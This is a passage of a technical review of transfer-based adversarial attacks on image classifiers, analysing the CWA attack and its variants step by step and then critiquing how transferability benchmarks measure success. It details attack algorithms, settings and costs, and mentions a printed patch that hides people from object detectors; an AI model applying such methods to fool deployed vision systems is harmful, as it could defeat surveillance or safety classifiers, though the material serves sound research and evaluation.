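To reduce curvature, CWA adapts a technique from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a 2020 method for training neural networks. Before each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It computes the gradient there and uses it for the update. As a result, training tends to avoid solutions that stop working when the parameters change slightly.

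Chen and colleagues apply the idea to pixels. An attacker wants a high loss, so the reverse step lowers it:

$$x_t^r = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t - r\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x_t, y))\right\}$$

$$x_t^f = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^r + \alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x_t^r, y))\right\}$$

In both formulas, $J$ is the loss on the surrogates' averaged logits. RAP has the same goal as SAM but runs a small attack at every iteration, while SAM uses one step. In tests by Chen and colleagues, RAP computed 3,400 gradients per surrogate and SAM with momentum computed 20.

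The attack then adds the whole movement, $x_t^f - x_t$, to its momentum total. Away from the perturbation limit, this movement is

$$\alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x_t^r, y)) - r\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x_t, y))$$

so part of the reverse step survives in the update. If a pixel's gradient has the same sign at both points, the pixel moves by $\alpha - r$. If the sign changes, it moves by $\alpha + r$ in the direction that the reversed image favours. This fits the appendix, where Chen and colleagues say that they minimise only the drop in loss between the image and its worst neighbour, whereas the original SAM minimises the worst neighbour's loss itself.

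### Steps through one surrogate at a time

The other aim is to bring the image close to every surrogate's peak. If the quadratic approximation holds, surrogate $i$'s gradient at $x$ is $g_i = H_i(p_i - x)$, and the distance to its peak follows from the gradient and the curvature. With one pixel, the distance is simply the slope divided by the curvature. With many pixels, the average squared distance satisfies

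$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x - p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2, \qquad M = \max_i \|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$$

Chen and colleagues then assume that the image is already at the best point for the ensemble, where the surrogates' gradients sum to zero. Expanding the square of that sum turns the right-hand side into

$$-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

They conclude from this result, their Theorem 3.2, that the attack should raise the dot products between the surrogates' gradients. But raising them can also make the gradients grow without limit, so they aim instead for a higher cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

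Computing the gradient of the cosine would require second derivatives. The cosine similarity encourager (CSE) avoids them with a trick from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly. CSE steps along each surrogate's gradient in turn, recomputing the gradient after every step.

A small example shows why the sequence matters. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, both at 0.5, and the two surrogates' losses are $J_1 = A$ and $J_2 = AB$. Their gradients with respect to $(A, B)$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(B, A)$, so the dot product is $B$. An ordinary step of size 0.1 along the sum of the gradients raises B by $0.1 \times 0.5$, to 0.55. If the attack instead steps along surrogate 1's gradient first, A rises to 0.6. A step along surrogate 2's gradient at the new image then raises B by $0.1 \times 0.6$, to 0.56, so the dot product ends at 0.56 instead of 0.55.

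In the opposite order there is no extra rise, because surrogate 1's gradient is the same everywhere. The average extra over both orders is 0.005, which equals $\beta^2/2$ for a step size $\beta$ of 0.1. For small steps in random order, with every gradient scaled to length 1, the total movement through $n$ surrogates is approximately

$$\beta \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2} + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{j<i}\nabla_x \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

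The left-hand sum raises the surrogates' losses, and each surrogate has equal influence. The right-hand sum moves the image towards places where the gradients agree. A larger $\beta$ gives agreement more weight.

### MI-CWA line by line

CWA takes SAM's reverse step and replaces the forward step with CSE. Adding momentum gives MI-CWA, the version that Chen and colleagues test most. It keeps two running totals, an inner one $\hat m$ and an outer one $m$, which both start at zero. Each iteration has five steps:

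1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the surrogates' averaged logits at the current image $x_t$.
2. Step backwards to a trial image, $x_t^0 = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t - r\operatorname{sign}(g)\}$.
3. For each surrogate $i$ from 1 to $n$, compute its gradient at the latest trial image, $g_i = \nabla J_i(x_t^{i-1}, y)$. Scale it to length 1 and add it to the inner total, $\hat m \leftarrow \mu\hat m + g_i/\|g_i\|_2$. Then move the trial image to $x_t^i = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{i-1} + \beta\hat m\}$.
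4. Add the overall movement to the outer total, $m \leftarrow \mu m + (x_t^n - x_t)$.
5. Discard the trial image and move the real one, $x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\operatorname{sign}(m)\}$.

The inner momentum accumulates gradients across surrogates, so the trial step for the fourth surrogate also follows the gradients of the first three. The printed algorithm never resets the inner momentum, so with six surrogates and ten iterations it ends up including 60 gradients. The outer momentum works as in MI-FGSM, except that it accumulates movements of the trial image instead of gradients.

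With $\epsilon = 16/255$, Chen and colleagues use $T = 10$, $\mu = 1$, $r = \epsilon/15$ (about 1.1 levels), $\alpha = \epsilon/5$ (3.2 levels) and $\beta = 50$. Each iteration therefore moves the real image by twice the usual MI-FGSM step of 1.6 levels. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the 16-level limit in five iterations.

### Where SSA enters

The appendix describes a general form of CWA in which other attacks can supply the reverse, inner and outer steps. To build SSA-CWA, the attacker replaces surrogate $i$'s gradient in step 3 with SSA's average over $N$ copies of the trial image:

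$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_x J_i\left(\mathcal{T}_k(x_t^{i-1}), y\right)$$

Each $\mathcal{T}_k$ is a fresh draw of SSA's random transformation. The attack then scales $\bar g_i$ to length 1 and continues as before.

The appendix doesn't spell out whether the reverse step also uses SSA's copies, but the published costs indicate that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues list 210 gradients per surrogate for SSA-CWA over ten iterations. With 20 copies, the trial steps account for 200 of them, which leaves one plain gradient per iteration for the reverse step. These are the costs for their six surrogates:

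| Attack | Gradients per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 60 | 0.8 |
| MI-CSE (no reverse step) | 60 | 1.0 |
| MI-CWA | 120 | 1.8 |
| SSA | 1,200 | 18.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 1,260 | 26.3 |

CWA adds only 5% to SSA's gradient count but 42% to its running time. One likely reason is that the surrogates' trial steps have to run one after another rather than in parallel. If the reverse step also used 20 copies, SSA-CWA would need 2,400 gradients.

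A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses the name SSA-CWA for a different algorithm. This version has no reverse step, and it begins the final move from the last trial image instead of the image at the start of the iteration. Without the reverse step, no step explicitly optimises for flatness, although averaging over SSA's copies may still favour flat regions. The algorithm is closer to SSA combined with CSE.

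Liu and colleagues also run the attack for 40 iterations on as many as 64 surrogates. With 20 copies per gradient, this requires up to 51,200 gradient computations per image. In their targeted tests with three victim models and two target labels, SSA-CWA succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 53% for MI-CWA.

### Does the expansion describe a real attack?

Chen and colleagues state most of their assumptions, but these lead to several problems that the paper does not address. The starting formula, for example, assumes a smooth peak with zero slope. The attacker can't change any pixel by more than epsilon, and the highest loss within that range may well lie at its edge, where the loss is still rising, so the formula needs a first-order term. If the slope there is 2 and the image is 0.2 away, that term alone lowers the loss by about 0.4, whatever the curvature.

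The surrogates' architecture also means that $H_i$ can at best describe a smoothed version of the loss. A standard ResNet's logits are piecewise linear in the pixels, so the space of possible images divides into regions where each logit is a linear function. Within any one region, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so it can't have a rounded peak there. Its peaks lie at the boundaries between regions or at the edge of the permitted range.

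Theorem 3.1 also assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. Without that condition, the bound can fail. Suppose one victim model has a curvature of 1 and a peak 0.1 away, and another has a curvature of 10 and a peak 0.3 away. The average of curvature times squared distance is 0.455, but the theorem's upper bound, the average curvature times the average squared distance, is only 0.275.

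A negative correlation is more likely if the models' slopes are similar. With one pixel, distance equals slope divided by curvature, so a sharper peak is closer. The bound then holds, but lower curvature may not help unless the slope falls too. At a slope of 2, a peak with curvature 10 is 0.2 away and the attacker falls 0.2 short of its height, as in the original example. If the curvature falls to 1 and the slope stays at 2, the peak is 2 away and the shortfall rises to 2.

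### Agreement or smaller gradients?

Theorem 3.2 has a more serious problem, because its bound does not reward agreement between gradients. Before Chen and colleagues rewrite it, the bound is $M/n$ times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. The angles between the gradients don't appear in it. If the gradients sum to zero, then

$$2\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j = -\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2$$

so raising the total of the dot products is the same thing as shrinking the gradients.

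If the gradients of two surrogates sum to zero, they must be exact opposites, such as $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$. The dot product of these two is −25. Halving both gradients raises it to −6.25, but the cosine stays at −1. With three or more surrogates, some pairs can have a positive cosine, but if $n$ gradients of equal length sum to zero, the average cosine between different surrogates is always $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.2 for six surrogates.

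The switch from dot products to cosines is also hard to justify under this assumption. Chen and colleagues make it to stop the gradients from exploding. But when the gradients sum to zero, the sum of their dot products is at most zero, and raising it makes the gradients smaller. The gradients can therefore explode only if the assumption is false, in which case the theorem no longer gives a reason to raise the dot products.

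The constant $M$ also brings the two aims into conflict. It depends on the inverse of the curvature, so it grows as the loss gets flatter. With one pixel, reducing the curvature from 10 to 1 raises $M$ from 0.01 to 1. The reverse step therefore weakens the guarantee meant to justify the trial steps.

Demontis and colleagues had earlier found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's and victim's gradients align, which gives a simpler reason to want the surrogates' gradients to agree. If the gradients of six different surrogates agree at some image, a seventh model's gradient may well point the same way. This argument doesn't depend on peaks or cancelling gradients, but the victim may still not resemble the surrogates.

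### How large are the trial steps?

Theorem B.1, which is proved separately, shows that the trial steps raise the cosine similarity when $\beta$ is close to zero, but Chen and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 50. The other step sizes imply that pixel values run from 0 to 1. A gradient of length 1 is spread over 150,528 values, so a trial step along it changes the pixel values by a root mean square of about 33 levels on the 0–255 scale before clipping, twice the perturbation limit. Later trial steps are usually even larger because the inner momentum keeps adding gradients.

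At this distance, the approximation behind the proof is no longer reliable. When Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$, the success rate rose at first and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to the approximation's growing error. Even so, the best setting was far outside the range the proof covers.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm visits the surrogates in random order, but the printed algorithm runs from 1 to $n$ every time. The proof also drops a term from the derivative of the cosine. Chen and colleagues justify this with a heatmap of a large matrix whose off-diagonal entries are almost zero, but there are billions of these entries, so their combined effect could still be large. The omission is reasonable anyway, because the missing term is proportional to the cosine, which is close to zero when the surrogates' gradients are nearly at right angles, as they are here.

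Large trial steps may also help because they make MI-CWA, in effect, sample widely separated points, much as PGN does. Clipping keeps each trial image within epsilon of the original photograph, but a pixel can still end up as far as 32 levels from its current value. The later surrogates compute their gradients at these distant images.

The reverse step moves each pixel by about one level, and the trial steps then move many pixels much further. So the reverse step can have only a small direct influence on the sign of the final update.

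### From the surrogates to the victim

The derivation averages over all possible victims, but the attacker can measure only the surrogates. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the surrogates as a random sample of the victims and assume that the models' peaks follow a Gaussian distribution around a common centre. They use the F-test, a standard statistical test, to argue that if the surrogates' peaks are close together, the victims' peaks probably are too. With six surrogates and a 5% error rate, the test as printed detects a difference between two attacks only if one spread is about five times the other.

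Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reject the random-sample assumption, because surrogates and victims can differ in architecture and training. Their own bound on how badly an attack does against victims has the form

$$\text{failure on victims} \le \text{failure on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{model difference} + \text{sampling error}$$

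leaving out constants. In this account, a flat solution helps with the surrogates' side of the problem, but the attacker must also choose surrogates that are vulnerable in the same ways as the victims. Zheng and colleagues put CWA among the methods that pursue flatness.

Their bound avoids CWA's quadratic approximation, but it can't be used to predict a success rate. With six surrogates, a 224-by-224 colour image, and a neighbourhood whose radius equals epsilon, the sampling error alone is above 70, on a scale where total failure is 1. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 26,000 surrogates.

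The kind of flatness may matter too. SAM and CWA target zeroth-order flatness, which measures how much the loss can change nearby. First-order flatness measures how steep the loss can be nearby. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) introduces AFA, an attack that targets both. In tests with pairs of surrogates, AFA had the highest success rates of the gradient-based attacks compared, which suggests that CWA's reverse step captures only part of what makes a region flat.

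### What the experiments support

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial examples that MI-FGSM and MI-CWA had built on six surrogates. To find the nearest loss peaks of adversarially trained victims, they ran white-box attacks on the victims starting from each example. The loss was flatter around MI-CWA's examples than around MI-FGSM's, and the peaks were much closer.

The plots show that the finished images have the two properties CWA is designed to produce, at least along the one direction plotted for each model. They don't show that these properties cause transfer. An attack that has greatly raised a victim model's loss has probably brought the image near a peak of that loss, so closeness to a peak may just be another sign that the attack succeeded.

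The measured gradient similarities are less impressive:

| Average cosine between gradients | MI-FGSM | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates with surrogates | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Surrogates with victims | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Victims with victims | 0.061 | 0.076 |

All three averages rise, as the theory predicts. The average similarity between surrogate and victim gradients rises by a third, which could matter over many steps, but the gradients remain almost at right angles. The similarity among surrogates, which the trial steps are supposed to increase, barely changes. If its average includes each surrogate's perfect similarity to itself, that alone contributes 1/6 (0.167), and the average between different surrogates would be about 0.02 for MI-FGSM and 0.03 for MI-CWA.

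The positive values are also evidence against the assumption in Theorem 3.2. If six gradients of equal length cancelled out, the average cosine between different surrogates would be −0.2. Unequal lengths could change this figure, but the measurements give no evidence that the gradients cancel.

MI-CWA uses twice as many gradients per iteration as MI-FGSM, but the extra computation doesn't explain CWA's advantage. Chen and colleagues compared success rates, averaged over 31 victim models, at different numbers of iterations. With only five iterations, MI-CWA did better than the other attacks did with any number tested. Five iterations of MI-CWA use 60 gradients, the same as ten iterations of MI-FGSM. The attacks also differ in other ways, and this comparison doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

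The most informative test removes momentum and tries the parts of CWA separately. The table averages the published results over 16 normally trained victims and eight adversarially trained ones:

| Attack without momentum | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| Reverse step only (SAM) | 84.1% | 36.5% |
| Trial steps only (CSE) | 89.7% | 73.6% |
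| Both (CWA) | 85.2% | 76.5% |

Both parts beat iterative FGSM, but they don't combine as well as the theory suggests. Adding the reverse step to CSE gained three points on adversarially trained victims but lost almost five on normally trained ones. CWA did worse than CSE on all 16 normally trained victims. With momentum, a reverse step of the right size did improve the overall average, so the two aims don't always conflict.

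The trial steps account for nearly all of the large gain on adversarially trained victims. Two of the six surrogates were also adversarially trained. Such networks usually have smaller gradients because their training makes them less sensitive to pixel changes, so averaging logits can leave them with little influence. CSE scales every surrogate's gradient to length 1, which gives those two surrogates a third of the total weight.

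Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, arguing that in other ensemble attacks the rest of the ensemble overwhelms the one surrogate that resembles the victim. However, equal scaling would prevent that imbalance even if the trial steps did nothing to make gradients agree. A useful control would compute all six gradients at the same image, scale each to length 1 and add them. If it matched CSE, the sequence of steps would be unnecessary.

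SMER also points towards this explanation. It uses the same single-surrogate steps and equal scaling, but it was designed to preserve the differences between surrogates. Both attacks work well despite their opposite theories.

CWA may also be a better optimiser. Chen and colleagues used it to design a printed patch that hides people from object detectors, with YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates. They measured the detectors' mean average precision, for which a lower score means a more successful attack. On new photographs, a patch optimised on YOLOv3 alone reduced that detector's score to 12.35, while the CWA patch reduced it to 2.32. On YOLOv5, the scores were 7.98 for a patch optimised on that detector alone and 2.06 for the CWA patch. The CWA patch beat the patches made for each surrogate, so part of its advantage does not come from transfer between models.

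Agreement between the surrogates' gradients may matter more in a large ensemble. Liu and colleagues found that as they added surrogates, up to 30, the averaged gradient in MI-FGSM shrank towards zero, which they attribute to gradients pointing in conflicting directions. CWA and SVRE avoided the problem. The average of 30 unrelated gradients would still be about 18% as long as a single one, and MI-FGSM rescales the gradient anyway, so a small average doesn't by itself stop the attack.

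The gradient of a targeted attack also shrinks toward zero once the combined model is almost certain of the chosen label, so some of the shrinkage could be because MI-FGSM had already succeeded on its surrogates. Its success rate against victim models kept rising with more surrogates but remained below CWA's.

In an independent comparison, averaging the surrogates' losses worked at least as well as more elaborate ensemble attacks. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, cites this comparison, which tested 13 attacks, including CWA and SVRE, in 17 combinations of surrogates and victims.

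## How is transferability measured, and what distorts the result?

Most papers on untargeted transfer-based attacks use roughly the same test as the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with 1,000 photographs, ten iterations and an epsilon of 16/255. The photographs usually come from the NIPS 2017 contest, as they do in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. Each is 299 by 299 pixels and has a true ImageNet label, plus a wrong label for targeted attacks.

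A shared protocol makes papers easier to compare, but this one doesn't specify which version of each model to use or how many gradients an attack may compute per iteration. It also doesn't require the victim models to classify the original photographs correctly, or test whether people notice the changes.

### Errors that the attack didn't cause

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the victim model's label for the adversarial example differs from the true label. This includes photographs that the model misclassified before the attack and still misclassifies after it. Such cases add little to the measured success rate against an accurate model, but they add a lot against adversarially trained models, which are usually less accurate on ordinary photographs.

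The adversarially trained model in the benchmark misclassifies 39.7% of the images from iterative FGSM, the weakest transfer method, while an undefended ViT misclassifies only 7.5%. Most of the adversarially trained model's errors would probably occur without an attack. The benchmark's tables don't list its error rate on unaltered photographs, but it is probably about 38%, because the lowest rate for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%, and an attack should seldom turn wrong answers into right ones. The targeted results fit this estimate. All but one of the targeted attacks score 0.3% or less on this model, which is compatible with a high clean error because such errors almost never match the attacker's chosen label.

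If the clean error is $c$, the reported success rate is $a$, and images that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, the attack has fooled the victim on a share

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

of the photographs that it originally got right. With $c$ at 38.4%, the benchmark's figures for the adversarially trained model change as follows:

| Attack | Reported success | Share of correct answers overturned |
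|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 2.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 3.6% |
| SSA | 46.0% | 12.3% |
| PGN | 49.0% | 17.2% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.5% |

Counting images the model already misclassified before the attack makes weak attacks look effective and hides the differences between attacks. SSA's reported success rate is only about an eighth higher than MI-FGSM's, but SSA causes the model to misclassify more than three times as many images that it had classified correctly. Results for the benchmark's noise-based defence probably have the same problem, since even iterative FGSM scores 26.2% against it.

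The simplest remedy is to use only photographs that every model classifies correctly, as Dong and colleagues did in 2017. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 such photographs from the contest set. It ran seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified between 0.4% and 2.2% of the resulting images. Its epsilon was 4/255, smaller than the benchmark's, which accounts for part of the difference between their results.

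This filter also introduces a bias, because images that every model gets right are likely to be easy to classify, and the set gets easier with each model added. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng et al.) found that images far from a model's decision boundary take many more queries to attack, and the filter probably favours such images. Success rates on filtered sets may therefore be too low for everyday photographs. Reporting each victim model's clean error beside its success rate avoids this bias without discarding images.

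Papers also differ in how they define success. *BlackboxBench* counts a transfer when the attack changes the victim model's label. If the model labels a dog as a wolf before the attack, the attack succeeds if the label changes to fox, but not if it stays wolf. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* calculates its "fooling rate" over all adversarial examples, while the survey by Gu and colleagues uses the same name for a rate that is not calculated over all of them.

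### Averages that include the surrogates

A single surrogate raised iterative FGSM's average in the 2026 benchmark by six points, and the effect is larger for ensemble attacks because they have more surrogates. Wang and colleagues use four of their eight standard models as surrogates for most ensembles and then average over all 13 models and defences. A plain ensemble gets 66.8% this way, but 52.2% on the nine models and defences that it didn't use. In the targeted test the published average is 26.2%, nearly all of it from the same four networks:

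| Plain ensemble, targeted | Success |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.7% |
| Inception v3 | 98.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40.4% |
| Best of the other nine | 0.9% |
| Average of the other nine | 0.3% |

The attack almost never transfers, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that it transfers a quarter of the time.

### Victims that resemble the surrogate

For years, researchers mostly tested attacks on convolutional networks, using other convolutional networks as surrogates. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* that this overestimates transfer because such networks share architectural biases. When they tested a broader range of victim models, the attacks' ranking changed, and no adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

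*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of victim models affects the result. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every victim classifies correctly, with epsilon at 8/255. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the skip gradient method and several image transformations fooled VGG-19 on 97% of the photographs and Inception v3 on 92%. The same adversarial images fooled ViT-B only 52% of the time. The average over all nine victims was 68%, but testing on VGG-19 and Inception v3 alone would have given about 95%.

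Architecture is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *BlackboxBench* tests 144 pairings of 12 models from four families. Attacks transferred well within each family, but also between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family. Training can matter as much as architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly in both directions between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

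Zheng and colleagues propose comparing two models by the perturbations they produce instead of by their architectures. For a given image, they estimate the distribution of each model's perturbations and measure how far apart the two distributions are, a quantity they call Adversarial Divergence. Pairs with low divergence had high transfer rates. An evaluator could use the measure to check whether a set of victim models is really varied, although calculating it requires access to both models in each pair.

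### The same name, different weights

A name such as "ResNet-50" refers to an architecture, which may have several sets of trained weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used model library, has updated its ResNets with training methods that make them more robust. They recommend using the newer weights because success against an old version may overstate the threat to current ones.

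Two sets of results from the same attack code suggest how much such details can matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the software library behind the 2026 benchmark, also with a ResNet-50 surrogate and epsilon at 16/255, but they obtained much lower success rates:

| Attack | ViT, benchmark | ViT-B, Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Swin, benchmark | Swin-B, Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
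| AWT | 60.0% | 39.2% | 81.3% | 46.4% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 33.8% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 65.0% | 96.3% | 67.2% |

Clean errors can't explain most of these gaps. The benchmark's ViT gets only 7.5% of the iterative FGSM images wrong, so its clean error is unlikely to be much higher. The gaps more likely come from different versions or sizes of the models, and the attack settings may also differ. The ranking of the attacks changes too, with MEF beating AWT on both victims in the benchmark but losing to it on both in the later test.

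### Weak baselines and unequal computation

A new attack can look good because its baseline is weak. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by building a stronger baseline from older techniques: random noise, resizing, shifting, random removal of parts of the perturbation and a variant of momentum. With one altered copy per iteration, the combination needs no more gradients than iterative FGSM, but it reduced the victim models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 42.4%.

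They then added newer methods to both baselines. One of these was NAA, which attacks the features inside the surrogate that contribute most to its output. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| | Victims' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 91.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with NAA | 72.7% |
| Combined older techniques | 42.4% |
| Combined older techniques with NAA | 42.6% |

NAA improved the weak baseline by 19 points but did not improve the strong one. The skip gradient method still helped when added to the combined techniques, lowering the victims' accuracy from 35.7% to 32.0% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

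Wang and colleagues found similar problems among the attacks in their benchmark. DEM, a 2020 attack, averages 68.1%, while LPM, a 2024 attack that masks patches of the image, averages 39.7%, and MaskBlock, a 2025 attack that masks one block at a time, averages 41.8%. They trace some overstated claims to comparisons across categories, such as testing a new image transformation against update rules like VMI-FGSM, which are usually weaker. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well each combines with attacks from other categories.

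Combining attacks can change which one looks most useful. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng et al.) tested 98 pairs of attacks. SIA, which applies a different transformation to each block of the image, worked best with an ensemble that averages logits, at 78.5%. Pairing SIA with CWA gave 77.1%, although CWA's results when used alone differ between benchmarks. Methods that retrain or fine-tune a single surrogate were the strongest category when used alone, but they were not the best methods to pair with SIA.

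Unequal computation is a separate problem, because one ten-iteration attack may compute 10 gradients and another 1,000. Li and colleagues compared three computationally intensive methods, including the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM, with baselines that used the same kinds of image alteration and the same number of gradients. Each baseline beat its corresponding method. The methods' gains had apparently come from averaging gradients over altered copies, which supports the earlier evidence that sampling neighbours accounts for most of the improvement.

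In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing attacks by running time, since an attacker wants the best result available before a deadline. Some attacks with faster iterations can run for more of them in the same time and reach higher success rates. But Zheng and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, CWA and other momentum methods got worse with extra iterations, which they attribute to gradients building up in the momentum term. A fair comparison should therefore let the baseline's time be used in whatever way works best, for instance on more copies per iteration.

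### From arrays of numbers to image files

Attack code usually works with decimal pixel values, and many researchers pass these straight to the victim model. A real attacker has to save the image as a file, which rounds a value of 121.6 to 122, and JPEG compression changes the image further. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is small compared with an epsilon of 16 but is an eighth of an epsilon of 4. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them.

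The victim model may also alter the image before classifying it. A typical ResNet-50 pipeline resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Li and colleagues observed that earlier evaluations often skipped these steps. Restoring them reduced the average success rate of iterative FGSM from 13.8% to 12.2%.

### How precise is a success rate?

Even a perfect protocol would give slightly different results with different photographs. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $m$ randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

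$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points for a success rate of 90% on 1,000 images. For 22% on 100 images, it is 8.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 30%. A measured rate of zero is also uncertain, because an attack with a true success rate of 0.6% would fail on all 500 images in about one test out of 20.

Because attacks are tested on the same images, the difference between two success rates can be measured more precisely than either rate alone. Suppose attack A fools a victim model on 450 of 1,000 images and attack B on 430. If the two sets of images were unrelated, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be 4.4 points. If both attacks used the same images and their results differed on only 60, with A alone succeeding on 40 and B alone on 20, the margin would shrink to 1.5 points, and chance would not easily explain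 the difference. Readers can make this calculation only if the researchers publish the result for each image.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of image selection with five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. Success rates varied little between the sets and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so 1,000 photographs are usually enough. The choice of victim models matters far more. In the 2026 benchmark, MEF fools VGG-16 95.3% of the time and ViT 68.4%, and using more photographs would not reduce that gap. Testing 1,000 photographs on 13 models also amounts to fewer than 13,000 independent tests, because a photograph that is easy to attack on one model is often easy on others.

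Many recent attacks, including SSA and OPS, use random numbers. Running them several times would show how much of one attack's small lead over another comes from luck.

### Is a change of 16 levels imperceptible?

Perturbations within the 16/255 limit can be visible, although papers often call them imperceptible. If the attacker raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16, the difference between them changes by 32 levels, about an eighth of the full range. This can appear as grain in a clear sky, though it may go unnoticed in a busy texture. Li and colleagues chose 8/255 for TA-Bench because they considered changes of that size almost imperceptible.

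Researchers can only find out whether people notice an attack by asking them. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for running such tests on attacks with no fixed pixel limit. In its experiments, how well an attack transferred between models was a poor predictor of whether people could detect it, so researchers need to measure the two separately. This result may not apply to attacks with a fixed limit, where a larger epsilon makes the perturbation both stronger and easier to see.

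Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to 16/255 for a different reason. They argue that a large perturbation may simply damage the picture, causing many models to err even if they share no specific weakness, so they prefer 4/255. The results are averages over three victim models, with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PGD is iterative FGSM with a random starting point.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
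|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The drop at 4/255 shows that success depends heavily on the limit, but it doesn't prove that the larger perturbations worked by damaging the image. An attack that exploits a weakness shared by the models would also become less effective if it could change each pixel only a quarter as much. PGD's low success rate at 16/255 suggests that a perturbation under this limit doesn't automatically cause errors, although PGD's changes may be smaller on average than OPS's. A more direct test would add random noise with the same average size as each attack's perturbation and count the resulting errors.

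The perturbation limit can also affect the ranking. In *BlackboxBench*, attacks on the surrogate's internal features, including NAA, generally needed a larger limit to perform well, so a comparison at 16/255 favours them and one at 4/255 would put them at a disadvantage. Testing at several limits would show where each attack begins to work.

### What targeted attacks add

A victim model that guessed at random among 1,000 labels would count as fooled 99.9% of the time in an untargeted test, but only 0.1% of the time in a targeted one. Targeted success is therefore much harder to achieve by damaging the image, and the model's errors on unmodified images add almost nothing to the targeted success rate.

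Targeted tests can also separate attacks that score similarly in untargeted tests. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T and BSR are only 2.4 points apart in the untargeted tests but average 56.6% and 23.6% in the targeted ones. On the ViT, L2T produces the chosen label 41.5% of the time and BSR only 4.4%.

A targeted attack usually needs more iterations than an untargeted one, so if a test stops too early, a low score may reflect unfinished optimisation rather than poor transfer. Wang and colleagues allow 300 iterations for targeted attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten iterations, and their targeted version of AWT fools its own surrogate only 13.6% of the time. Its score of zero on the victim models is therefore weak evidence about whether a completed attack would transfer.

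In the 2026 benchmark, targeted attacks have near-zero success rates on the adversarially trained model, except for OPS, which is listed at 45.2%. Its listed rate on the undefended ViT is 13.0%. OPS has higher rates on all five defences than on any standard model except the surrogate, and no other targeted attack shows this pattern. The defence figures may count any wrong label as a success, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

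### How the benchmarks differ

*BlackboxBench* uses the same contest photographs as the 2026 benchmark but covers more kinds of test. It adds the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and runs 30 transfer-based attacks in both targeted and untargeted form. It limits the perturbation either with the usual cap on the change to each pixel value or with a cap on the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot if the others change little.

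The best update rule depends on the type of perturbation limit. Under the usual limit, PGN performs best among the optimisation methods. Under the other, variance tuning performs best in untargeted attacks, and NI-FGSM, a small variation on MI-FGSM, performs best in targeted ones.

| Benchmark | ImageNet photographs | Surrogates | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 from the contest | Mostly one ResNet-50 | 8 standard models, 5 defences |
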